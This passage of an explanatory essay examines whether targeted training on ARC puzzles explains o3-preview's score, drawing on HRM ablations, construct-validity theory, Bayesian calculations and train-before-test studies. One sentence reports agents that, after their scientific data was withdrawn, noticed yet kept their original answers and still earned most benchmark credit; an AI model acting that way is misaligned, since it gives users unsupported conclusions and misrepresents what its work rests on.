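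The released model's score limits the sceptical view. If OpenAI's description of the training is accurate, the model reached 53% with no direct training on ARC. That is almost three times o1-preview's score and about equal to the best ARC-specific entry on the same set. ARC Prize notes that typical systems relying on a single chain of reasoning had levelled off at around 30%. So most of the progress since o1-preview didn't require training on the 300 puzzles, though that training may have helped with the rest.

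### Systems that trained openly on ARC

Some developers openly trained systems for ARC, and their results give an idea of how much such training can raise scores. The table compares these results with those of OpenAI's models. The semi-private and private sets contain different puzzles, so small score differences between rows that use different sets mean little.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Set | Stated training on ARC |
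|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 18% | Semi-private | Not stated |
| Released o3, medium | 53% | Semi-private | None directly |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | Semi-private | 300 public training puzzles |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | Semi-private | The same |
| The ARChitects, 2024 | 53.5% | Private | Endless variants of the 400 training puzzles, plus each hidden puzzle's examples |
| MindsAI, 2024 | 55.5% | Private | Public evaluation puzzles and synthetic ones, plus each hidden puzzle's examples |
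| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, 2025 | 32% | Semi-private | Public puzzles, plus the tested puzzles' examples |

The ARChitects won the 2024 competition because MindsAI chose not to publish its code. Both teams used test-time training. When the system receives a hidden puzzle with, for example, three example pairs, it makes more pairs by rotating and mirroring the grids. Eight orientations turn three pairs into 24, and swapping the colours turns these into hundreds. The system briefly fine-tunes its language model on these pairs, uses the changed model to produce the output grid, and returns to the original model for the next puzzle. This breaks no rule, because the example pairs are part of the question.

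The ARChitects also prepared their model in advance. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes their use of RE-ARC, a program that generates unlimited new grids for the 400 public training puzzles without adding new rules. The team chose it to stay close to the intended challenge. Other researchers went further and released 400,000 synthetic ARC-like puzzles. The 300 puzzles that OpenAI mentioned were few by the competition's standards.

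Training on old puzzles had done little for models that predict the output grid directly unless they could also learn from each new puzzle at test time. Chollet and colleagues write that no such model had scored above 11% without this adaptation, whereas the best with it reached about 40%. The 11% can't apply to every puzzle set, since their own leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private puzzles, but the gap is still large.

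Teams in the 2024 competition that had far more ARC data than o3-preview scored 20 points lower, which suggests that ARC data alone couldn't have produced o3-preview's score. But those teams used small models and little computation. The ARChitects' model had eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and each entry could use about 10 dollars' worth of computation for all 100 puzzles, half the cost of running o3-preview on one. The same data might have helped a stronger model more.

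A score in the fifties is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it might seem. In the first competition, in 2020, entrants mostly used brute-force search, trying huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one fit the examples. The best single entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, and all the entries combined solved 49%. Chollet and colleagues conclude that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 carries little information about general intelligence. On that view, o3-preview's success on the puzzles that no 2020 entry solved is the more informative part of its score.

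### What removing ARC data did to a small model

Somebody did remove the ARC data and measure the change for one system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). HRM is a network with only 27 million parameters, built by Sapient, a company in Singapore. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), Guan Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 41% on the public evaluation set. They credited its design, in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out details, somewhat as they believe the brain does.

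In August 2025, ARC Prize checked this explanation in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It first confirmed that the system worked on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%. It then ran ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time and measure the change. When ARC Prize replaced the brain-inspired design with an ordinary network of the same size, the score stayed within about five points of the original. Letting the model revise its answer mattered much more. One round of revision during training added 13 points, and using eight passes instead of one doubled the score.

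The ablation most relevant to the o3 question changed which puzzles HRM trained on. HRM had originally trained on 960 puzzles: the 400 public training puzzles, 160 from a related benchmark called ConceptARC, and the example pairs from the 400 evaluation puzzles it would be scored on. The training data excluded the answers to the test inputs, so there was no leak. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only the evaluation puzzles' example pairs, its score fell from 41% to 31%.

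Training on 560 additional ARC-style puzzles raised this model's score by about ten points. Without them it still scored 31%, about three quarters of its full score. Even the 31% includes some learning across puzzles, because the model trained on all 400 together. A stricter experiment would train a fresh copy on each puzzle alone. ARC Prize did not have time to run it, but expected a result near the 21% scored by CompressARC, which trains this way. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC as a 76,000-parameter network that starts from random values for each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle.

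HRM depends entirely on having trained on the tested puzzles. When answering, it receives the input grid and a label identifying the puzzle, but not the puzzle's examples, so it has to learn during training which rule goes with which label. The Tiny Recursive Model, a later and even smaller model, builds on HRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that its accuracy on the public evaluation set fell from 40% to zero when researchers gave it a blank or random label. This doesn't prove that the model memorised answers, because the label is its only way of knowing the rule, and a wrong label is like giving a person the examples from a different puzzle.

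We can only guess how far the ten points carry over to o3. HRM began with no knowledge, so it had to learn from the other puzzles what an object or a mirror image is. A large language model has probably learned such concepts elsewhere and might gain less. Or it might gain more, because it can use 300 puzzles to learn habits that a tiny network has no room for, such as checking a guessed rule against every example. The ablations do show how unreliable explanations of a score can be before someone tests them, since Wang and colleagues knew their own system well and its central design still turned out to matter little.

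### The missing experiment

Measuring how the 300 ARC puzzles affected o3-preview's score would have required two versions of the model. OpenAI would have removed any copies of ARC puzzles from the pretraining text of both, then trained them from the same starting point, with the same methods and for the same length of time. One version's training would have included the 300 puzzles, and the other's would have included unrelated tasks instead. ARC Prize would then have given both versions the same 100 hidden puzzles, with the same prompt and six attempts at each. The effect would have been the difference between the two scores.

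The result would be easier to interpret with a third version, trained on exercises that use ARC's grid format but none of its reasoning, such as copying a grid or counting its rows. One reader of *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* suggested that the training mainly taught o3 how to format its answers and how to approach such puzzles. The post's author doubted that strong models fail because of formatting. If the third version did as well as the one trained on real puzzles, the reader would be right about the formatting.

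With 100 puzzles, the experiment could only detect a fairly large effect. Suppose the versions trained with and without ARC data got different results on 20 puzzles. The version trained with ARC data would have to solve about 15 of those 20, a lead of ten percentage points, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. An effect the size of HRM's would be barely detectable.

*ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* suggests that most of o3's score came from training on the ARC data, since OpenAI would presumably have published the result if a version without that training had done as well. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI may never have tested such a version. The test itself would have been cheap, since six attempts at 100 puzzles cost about $2,000. But if the ARC puzzles were mixed into o3's general training, as OpenAI's employees said, there may have been no version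 without them to test. Making one would have meant repeating part of a very expensive training run to answer a question about a single benchmark.

The possible results would have meant quite different things:

- If the untrained version had also scored about 75%, the objection to comparing o3-preview with untrained models would have lost its force. The model would have worked out an unfamiliar kind of puzzle without preparation, which is what Chollet designed ARC to detect.
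- If it had scored about 20%, close to o1-preview, nearly all of the jump would have come from 300 examples. That would still be impressive, since the hidden puzzles had new rules and 300 is a small number to learn from. But it would show quick learning after people had chosen the right material, and users could not expect the same on a task for which nobody had prepared the model.
- If it had scored about 55%, the model would have had considerable ability of its own and a substantial benefit from the training. The version with format exercises would then matter most, because it could show whether the missing 20 points came from misread grids or from rules the model couldn't find.

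The released o3 makes the second result less likely but can't rule it out, because it was a different model. It fits the other two results about equally well.

Later models have passed o3-preview's score. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 97.5% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so scoring above 75% did not depend on anything peculiar to o3-preview. But unless the developer discloses what the model trained on, this result can't show that a model would score that high without ARC data. Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour codes suggests that at least some later models have trained on such data. OpenAI did say that the released o3 had no direct training on ARC, but that model's best complete result was 53%.

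## Does training for a test invalidate the score?

Marcus objected that o3-preview's score was not comparable with a person's, because the model had trained on hundreds of puzzles. Critics can make the same complaint about any model that has had targeted training, meaning training on data that the developer chose or made because it resembles a particular test. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

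1. A score supports a claim of general skill only if general skill explains the score better than rival explanations do.
2. Targeted training supplies a rival explanation, which is that the model has a narrow competence covering tasks like those on the test and little else.
3. People outside the company cannot tell which explanation is right.
4. Therefore, the score does not support the claim of general skill.

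Each premise needs revision, and the revised premises support only the conclusion that targeted training makes a high score weaker evidence of general skill. How much weaker depends on how well a model could have scored with narrow competence alone.

### Why a score needs explaining

Premise 1 comes from psychological testing. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed tests of attributes that nobody can measure directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, which they called constructs. To show that a test has construct validity, a researcher must find out which attributes account for people's results on it.

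In their example, the scores on a test correlate (at 0.50) with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the psychologist only wants to predict sweating. If she claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at such news. Ambition would become an unlikely explanation if the scores also correlated with an established anxiety scale (0.68) and with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students (0.45), but hardly at all with social class, career aims or values.

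An ARC score could reflect general reasoning or narrow competence. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone, so they need to know what else the model can do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives two standard requirements for validity. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely tied to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

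*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) applies this approach to claims that language models can reason. In the psychological theory Freiesleben starts from, reasoning is made up of many narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, judging a syllogism or planning several steps ahead, and is related to other abilities, such as working memory. A benchmark with one type of task can therefore miss important parts of reasoning, a fault known as construct underrepresentation. Freiesleben sees an advantage in testing machines, because researchers can easily run more benchmarks on the same model, while psychologists struggle to test the same people on many different abilities.

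Many benchmark designers do not show that their tests measure the intended skill. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered some evidence of construct validity, and that 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others for similar abilities. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but want more clarity from anyone who treats it as a test of "logical reasoning". A benchmark can also give credit for the wrong thing without any targeted training. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tasks in which AI agents are supposed to draw conclusions from scientific data. When the researchers withdrew the data, the agents often noticed but kept their original answers, and the benchmark still awarded 77% of its credit.

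So rival explanations are common. Large models have trained on much of the public web, and almost any test people write will resemble something there. One objection, then, is that if any resemblance disqualified a result, almost no result could count.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, makes a similar objection to the view that a theory gains support only from facts it was not designed to fit. Suppose a theory correctly predicts a hundred observations, and scientists then adjust it to fit one more. On that view, the adjusted theory has no support, because they designed it to fit all 101 observations, while the less accurate original keeps its support. A strict ban on targeted training has an equally odd result. A model that did well on a test without preparation would lose all credit if its developer then trained it on the published questions and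 its score rose slightly.

Premise 1 is still too strict if a defender of the argument reads it as allowing rival explanations as long as general skill is the better one. That reading avoids the absurd result, but a score can support a claim of general skill even when narrow competence remains the more likely explanation. Similarly, a medical test that raises the probability of a disease from 10% to 30% supports the diagnosis, even though the patient probably doesn't have the disease. How strongly a score supports the claim depends on how much more probable the score is if the model has the general skill than if it does not.

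### Hidden questions

Developers can defend a score by pointing out that the test questions were still hidden. This rules out memorised answers and supports predictions about more questions from the same source. Whether it supports anything broader depends on whether a fact can support a theory that scientists built to fit it, which philosophers of science have debated for decades. Philosophers call evidence "use-novel" if nobody used it to build the theory. Hidden questions are use-novel because the developer built the model without them.

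Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, explains what use-novel evidence can add. He imagines a 19th-century physicist who believes that light is a wave but doesn't know the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. She sends the light through two slits and measures the pattern of bright and dark fringes on a screen. Her theory then gives the wavelength:

$$\lambda = \frac{dX}{\sqrt{X^2 + D^2}}$$

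where $d$ is the distance between the slits, $D$ is the distance to the screen and $X$ is the distance from the central fringe to the next one. If light is a wave, the measurement is excellent evidence for this wavelength. But it gives a doubter no reason to believe that light is a wave, since the physicist assumed that from the start. Worrall calls this conditional support. To persuade the doubter, she could use her result to predict the pattern that the same light makes with a single slit. If the prediction succeeds, it supports the wave theory as a whole.

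Targeted training is comparable to the two-slit measurement because the developer uses published puzzles to adjust the model. Scoring the model on hidden puzzles of the same kind is rather like repeating the two-slit experiment with the same lamp. The new measurements are use-novel, but they would match the old ones whether or not light was a wave. A different type of reasoning test would be closer to the single-slit experiment. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ARC because each hidden puzzle has its own rule, but it becomes fairer as training covers more of those rules.

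In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, Mayo (2014) argues that data can be good evidence for a hypothesis whether or not they are novel. They are good evidence if they fit the hypothesis and such a good fit would be improbable were it false. She calls a test that meets this standard severe. After somebody dented her 1976 Camaro, the search for the culprit began with looking for a car whose tail fin matched the dent. When the police had the driver of one such car back into hers, the fit was perfect, and his fin had silver paint chips on it. The dent was not use-novel, because it had already been used to find the suspect. It was still strong evidence against him, because an innocent driver's car would have been very unlikely to match so well.

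Conversely, a score on hidden questions can be novel but not severe. The test had little chance of exposing a lack of general skill if a model with only narrow competence would often have reached the same score. Hiding the questions therefore doesn't rebut premise 2.

Dellsén also argues that, for a scientific theory, "scientists built it to fit the data" and "it is correct" are not competing explanations, since both can be true. Similarly, a model might have practised on a hundred thousand puzzles and also have become good at reasoning. Narrow competence is a rival explanation to general skill only if it is defined as excluding general skill. Learning that a developer used targeted training therefore shows that the model could have reached the score without general skill, but it is not direct evidence that the model lacks it.

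### Practice and coverage

Practice alone doesn't invalidate a score. People practise for tests too, and nobody concludes that they have learned nothing. As Freiesleben explains, people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists often model this pattern with a single general factor. A person's score on one test is therefore informative about their other abilities, even after some practice, although heavy coaching can inflate it. Freiesleben thinks the human pattern is a sensible starting point for studying language models but warns that it may not hold for them. Decades of research support inferring people's abilities from their scores, but a model's developer has to supply evidence that the same inference works for the model.

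A more radical objection is that covering a wide enough range of problems is the same as having the skill. Someone who can solve every quadratic equation has that skill, however many exercises it took to learn. If a model has practised so many kinds of puzzle that it can solve any new one, it might seem pointless to say that it lacks the "real" ability.

This is right when the claim concerns a limited range of tasks, as Chollet conceded. It is less convincing for a claim about reasoning in general, because nobody can list every situation that calls for reasoning and check that the training covered it. Coverage is also a matter of degree. A model trained on coloured grids may also do well on number sequences and syllogisms that its developer never thought of, which would make its competence wider than its training suggests. If that competence is wide enough, it will not matter to users whether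 it counts as "general".

Premise 2 therefore needs to state the range of tasks it covers, which fits Angulo and colleagues' view that developers should name the ability they claim. Narrow skill at grid puzzles is a rival explanation for the score only if the claim extends beyond grid puzzles.

### What outsiders can find out

How a model acquired an ability can matter when we judge whether it has that ability. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) offer a reason in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. All measurements contain some random error, and a theory that follows the data too closely fits the errors along with the real pattern. This is called overfitting, and it makes the theory predict new data badly. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that building a theory to fit known data is a fault only when the method fails to guard against overfitting.

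The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes their example of two scientists. Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part of a dataset and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator forms hers after seeing all of it. If other scientists can examine both theories, they can judge directly whether either is overfitted. One way is to calculate a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity:

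$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting curve}) - k$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose that a straight line with two parameters fits some data with a log probability of −12, and that a wavy curve with ten parameters manages −6. The line scores −14 and the curve −16, so the line should predict new data better, despite its poorer fit. Once scientists can make this calculation, it no longer matters who predicted what. If they can't see the theories, Penny's success is a reason to prefer hers, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed.

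People outside an AI company are in this second position. The formula doesn't help them, because language models have billions of parameters and can still do well on new text. They also can't look inside a model to see whether it reasons. According to Freiesleben, research on the internal workings of language models has mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. The training history is a substitute for inspecting the model directly.

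A model's training history also affects whether its score is evidence that the developer's methods will work elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Roger White compares a scientist choosing a theory to an archer. If her theory fits a fact she did not design it to fit, that is evidence that she aims well when she chooses theories, but a fit she designed is not. By the same reasoning, a high score without targeted training is a reason to trust the developer's general methods on the next task, whereas a high score after such training may only show that the developer can prepare a model for a test.

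Premise 3 still overstates how little outsiders know. Earlier ARC record holders trained on the same public puzzles and scored lower, which is evidence that ARC data alone doesn't explain o3-preview's score. But a larger system could have learned more test-specific tricks from those puzzles. And if every competitor had narrow training, the comparison between them may be fair without showing that any of them has general skill.

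Outsiders can also give the model other tests, though those results may need interpreting too. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong results on established reasoning benchmarks struggled with tasks in constructed languages. The paper considers whether the new tasks call for a different ability or some of the benchmarks measure reasoning less well than their designers believed. It favours the second explanation because it holds that much of what people call reasoning requires the ability to abstract from meaning. That is plausible, but the disagreement between the tests isn't enough to establish it. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests of the same attribute fail to correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the attribute.

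Developers could remove much of the uncertainty by saying what they trained their models on. *State of the field*, a review of the philosophical debate, cites a remark by Gardner that lying about whether one predicted evidence or only accommodated it would be like fabricating results. The comparison applies to AI because two identical scores can differ greatly in value as evidence, depending on the training behind them.

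### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much the value can differ. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that a model has a certain general skill, and $S$ the observation that it gets a high score. Then

$$P(G \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(S \mid G)\,P(G) + P(S \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.30 that the model has the skill. Without targeted training, a model with the skill gets a high score with probability 0.80, and a model without it does so with probability 0.05. After a high score, the probability of general skill is

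$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.30}{0.80 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.24}{0.275} \approx 0.87$$

Targeted training makes a high score more likely in both cases. Suppose the probabilities become 0.90 and 0.50. The same high score now gives

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.30}{0.90 \times 0.30 + 0.50 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.27}{0.62} \approx 0.44$$

The score has raised the reader's probability that the model has the general skill from 0.30 to 0.44, so it is still evidence of that skill, though much weaker evidence than before. Under Premise 1, the reader would dismiss the score because the model still probably lacks the skill, and general skill is therefore not the better explanation.

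The result depends heavily on how often a model without general skill would score well after targeted training. The following table varies only that rate.

| Chance of a high score without general skill | Probability of general skill after a high score |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 |

The original argument's conclusion that the score is no evidence of general skill holds only in the last row, where a model with narrow competence does exactly as well as one with general skill. That may be close to the truth for an easy test with a few kinds of question. It is less likely for ARC-AGI-2, where NVIDIA's small model failed most of the puzzles despite heavy practice. Mayo's approach doesn't use the starting probability of 0.30. Severity depends on the number in the left column, which targeted training raised from 0.05 to 0.50 in the example.

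A reader who doesn't know whether the developer used targeted training ends up in between. If the reader thinks targeted training is as likely as not, whether or not the model has general skill, the chance of a high score averages 0.85 with the skill and 0.275 without it. The probability of general skill after a high score is then 0.57. A developer that has not used targeted training has a good reason to say so and let others check, because this would raise the probability to 0.87.

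Further evidence can restore much of what targeted training takes away. Suppose the model with a probability of 0.44 now takes an audit test, a second test of the same skill that nobody prepared it for. It passes with probability 0.70 if it has the general skill and 0.10 if not. Using the unrounded probability of 0.4355, a pass gives

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.4355}{0.70 \times 0.4355 + 0.10 \times 0.5645} \approx 0.84$$

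and a failure gives

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.4355}{0.30 \times 0.4355 + 0.90 \times 0.5645} \approx 0.20$$

Passing the audit test without the earlier score would have given 0.75, so the targeted score still added some evidence. The calculation assumes that narrow competence at the first test doesn't help a model pass the audit test. If the two tests were so similar that a model with only narrow competence had a 0.60 probability of passing the audit test, a pass would raise the figure only from 0.44 to 0.47. An audit test therefore has to differ from the training material while still measuring the same skill.

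### Selective standards

Optimists and sceptics can both use these ideas selectively, to explain away only the results they dislike. An optimist might take o3-preview's high score on ARC-AGI-1 as a sign of general reasoning, but blame the prompt or the format for the released o3's very low score on ARC-AGI-2. A sceptic might attribute the high score to training on ARC puzzles, but take the low one as proof that the model can't reason.

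The sceptic's position can be consistent. In the example with targeted training, a low score would have reduced the probability of general skill from 0.30 to 0.08, because a model with the skill would rarely fail after so much preparation. But a sceptic can't also say that a high score would have shown nothing. If models with and without general skill are equally likely to score high, they are also equally likely to score low, so a low score would show nothing either. Similarly, an optimist who would explain away any failure on an audit test can't count a pass as evidence of general skill.

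Mayo describes an extreme case of explaining away. Immanuel Velikovsky believed that a comet had caused worldwide catastrophes in ancient times. When critics pointed to cultures whose records didn't mention them, he replied that the people had collective amnesia. He could have said this about any such culture, whether or not anyone there had forgotten anything. An optimist about AI can explain away a low score in the same way by saying that the prompt must have been bad, and a sceptic can explain away a high one by saying that the model must have been secretly trained on similar questions.

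Either explanation may still be true in a given case. Mayo compares Velikovsky with the astronomers who tested Einstein's theory of gravity during the 1919 solar eclipse. They rejected one set of photographs that seemed to contradict the theory because the sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror. This was fair because they could check the photographs for such distortion. Researchers can similarly test the excuse about format by giving the model trivial exercises in the same format. They can test the suspicion of secret training by examining the training data or by writing new questions of an unfamiliar kind.

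It also helps to say before a test what would count as success or failure. Otherwise a developer might run five audit tests and report only the best result. If a model without general skill has a 0.10 chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it will pass at least one of the five with probability 0.41. A reader who knew this should raise the probability of general skill from 0.44 to 0.65, instead of to the 0.84 that passing a single test would justify. Sceptics can do the reverse by running many tests and reporting the worst failure.

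Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure from educational testing that could be adapted here. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw and the conditions under which it would follow, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Before testing a model trained on ARC-like puzzles, for example, a developer and its critics could agree on an audit test with a different format and different kinds of rules. They might decide that a score of 60% or more would support a claim about unfamiliar puzzles in general, a score below 40% would limit the claim to coloured grids, and anything in between would be inconclusive. They could also agree on how to check whether the model had understood the instructions.

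Evidence can be strong even if nobody planned to look for it. Two examples are the dent in Mayo's car and Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour code.

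## Giving every model the same preparation

Outsiders rarely know how much each model has been trained on tasks like those in a test. To compare models without this information, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose training all of them on the same large set of relevant tasks before testing them. A model that has already been trained on similar tasks should gain little from this, while a model that hasn't should catch up. If one of them still scores higher afterwards, unequal training on such tasks is a less likely explanation.

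They liken this to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

### Older and newer models

The team tried the method on 56 openly available base models, which had been pretrained but, as far as their developers' reports showed, not fine-tuned. The models range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters and date from March 2021 to June 2024, so they are now old, though researchers still use the method.

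The team split the models into older and newer groups at November 2023. Around then, technical reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining, so the newer models had probably been trained on more benchmark-like data. Moving the date by two months in either direction made little difference. The team tested the models on GSM8K and MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions about world knowledge.

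More pretraining also raises scores, whatever the model practised. To allow for this, the team estimated each model's pretraining computation $C$, in arithmetic operations, as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ is the share of questions a model gets right, and $r$ is the share it would get right by guessing. The threshold $c_e$ is the value of $\log C$ below which models do no better than guessing. Above it, accuracy rises by $\alpha$ for each unit increase in $\log C$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The important number is $\theta$, the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining computation. It was 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K,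 or about 7 and 19 percentage points.

Next, the team fine-tuned every model. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training splits of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. Each model went through the data three times. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' lead nearly disappeared.

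The procedure did not guarantee this result. If newer models had been better for some other reason, such as cleaner pretraining text, part of their lead should have remained, as it did on some harder benchmarks. The table shows the gap between newer and older models, in percentage points, at equal pretraining computation.

| Benchmark | Gap before | Gap after | Still statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
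| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH (a mix of difficult tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU Pro (harder, with ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark) | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

For the last five benchmarks, the team reused the models they had fine-tuned for MMLU or GSM8K. They suspect this practice didn't match MMLU Pro and MATH closely enough. For example, most of the practice questions had four options, so the models had learned to choose between A, B, C and D. When the team cut MMLU Pro to four options, the gap after fine-tuning shrank to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. That supports their explanation for MMLU Pro, but newer models might also be slightly better at hard questions.

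A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real. In a second analysis, the team estimated how much of the newer models' lead came from anything other than practice. The estimate for GSM8K was zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a real advantage of up to about six points would also fit the data. The MMLU estimate is much more precise, with a standard error of 0.9.

### Two models that change places

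Two invented models show how equal preparation can reverse a ranking. Alder is an older model with $10^{24}$ operations of pretraining. Birch is newer and had about a third as much, $10^{23.5}$. Let $\alpha$ be 0.10 with logarithms to base 10, $c_e$ 22, $r$ 0.25 and $\theta$ 0.07, and ignore the noise. As released, the models score

$$A_{\text{Alder}} = 0.10 \times (24 - 22) + 0.25 = 0.45$$

$$A_{\text{Birch}} = 0.10 \times (23.5 - 22) + 0.07 + 0.25 = 0.47$$

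Now both models train on the same 100,000 practice questions. Suppose this removes Birch's bonus for being newer and lowers the threshold $c_e$ to 21 for both:

$$A_{\text{Alder}} = 0.10 \times (24 - 21) + 0.25 = 0.55$$

$$A_{\text{Birch}} = 0.10 \times (23.5 - 21) + 0.25 = 0.50$$

Alder gains ten points and Birch three, so Alder now leads. Birch is still the better choice for someone who wants to use a model without further training, but anyone planning to fine-tune one for this kind of task would do better with Alder.

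The 56 real models also changed rank, moving an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 21 in one case. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had looked clearly better on MMLU and GSM8K than Meta's Llama 2 and an older research family called Pythia, which did no better than guessing. After fine-tuning, all three families scored about as well as expected from the amount of computation used to pretrain them.

After the adjustment, the apparent improvement since November 2023 in scores at equal computation shrank to about a sixth of its former size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. AI could still have been improving overall, because developers kept using more computation. Newer models could also be much cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, roughly matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had needed a similar amount of pretraining computation.

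### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning might help a model show what it already knows, or it might teach the model something new. The scores alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the answer affects how to interpret the newer models' lead.

On MMLU, the newer models' lead seems to have come mostly from skill at multiple-choice tests. The usual version lists four options, and the model picks a letter. The team also ran a version without the list, in which the model's choice was the answer it rated most likely to follow the question. The lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. Both versions required the same knowledge, so the newer models apparently had little more of it than the older ones.

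The practice also carried over to other tests in the same format. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice questions also removed the newer models' lead on HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, the two benchmarks that the team had rewritten as multiple-choice questions. (ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles.)

There is no similar check for GSM8K, and training on 600,000 mathematics problems could well teach a model some mathematics. If so, the newer models' 19-point lead was a real difference in skill, and the older models gained that skill when they were given the same preparation. A parent choosing a homework helper in early 2024 would then still have been right to prefer a newer model.

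The team also created such a lead on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the larger pre-November 2023 models. These copies beat the untouched originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models had led older ones. After both groups received the same further fine-tuning, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test. Practice can therefore produce a lead of this size, and the adjustment can remove a lead known to come from practice. It is an inference that the newer models gained their lead the same way, since most of their developers did not publish the pretraining data.

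### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models score no better than chance, but scores rise sharply once models pass a certain size. Researchers call this emergence, and some worry that a developer who has only tested small models might not foresee a new ability.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice lowers the amount of pretraining computation at which scores begin to rise. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations before fine-tuning and at $5.6 \times 10^{20}$, about 23 times less, after fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions. A straight line relating score to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation between models before fine-tuning and 95% after. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on 320,000 practice problems lowered the starting point about 17-fold.

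An earlier explanation for the sudden jumps was all-or-nothing scoring, which hides a model's progress toward the right answer. The team tested this on MMLU with a score that accounts for the probability the model gives each option, and the jump remained. Small models may have had some of the knowledge but been unable to use it in a multiple-choice test. Fine-tuning small models on a task before testing them could therefore give developers a better forecast of how larger ones will perform.

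### Whether rankings agree afterwards

One way to check whether a changed ranking is better is to see whether it holds up on other benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training examples, and then scored the resulting 1,464 models on the corresponding tests.

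To measure agreement between two rankings, they took every possible pair of models and counted how often both rankings put the pair in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

This measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the models as released, tau averaged 0.52 across pairs of benchmarks. After equal preparation it averaged 0.76, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. The 61 models can be paired in 1,830 ways. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average disagreed about which model was better in about 440 of those pairs before the preparation and about 220 after it. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately at first, with a tau of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

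Showing each model five worked examples in the prompt, a much cheaper kind of preparation, raised the average only to 0.61.

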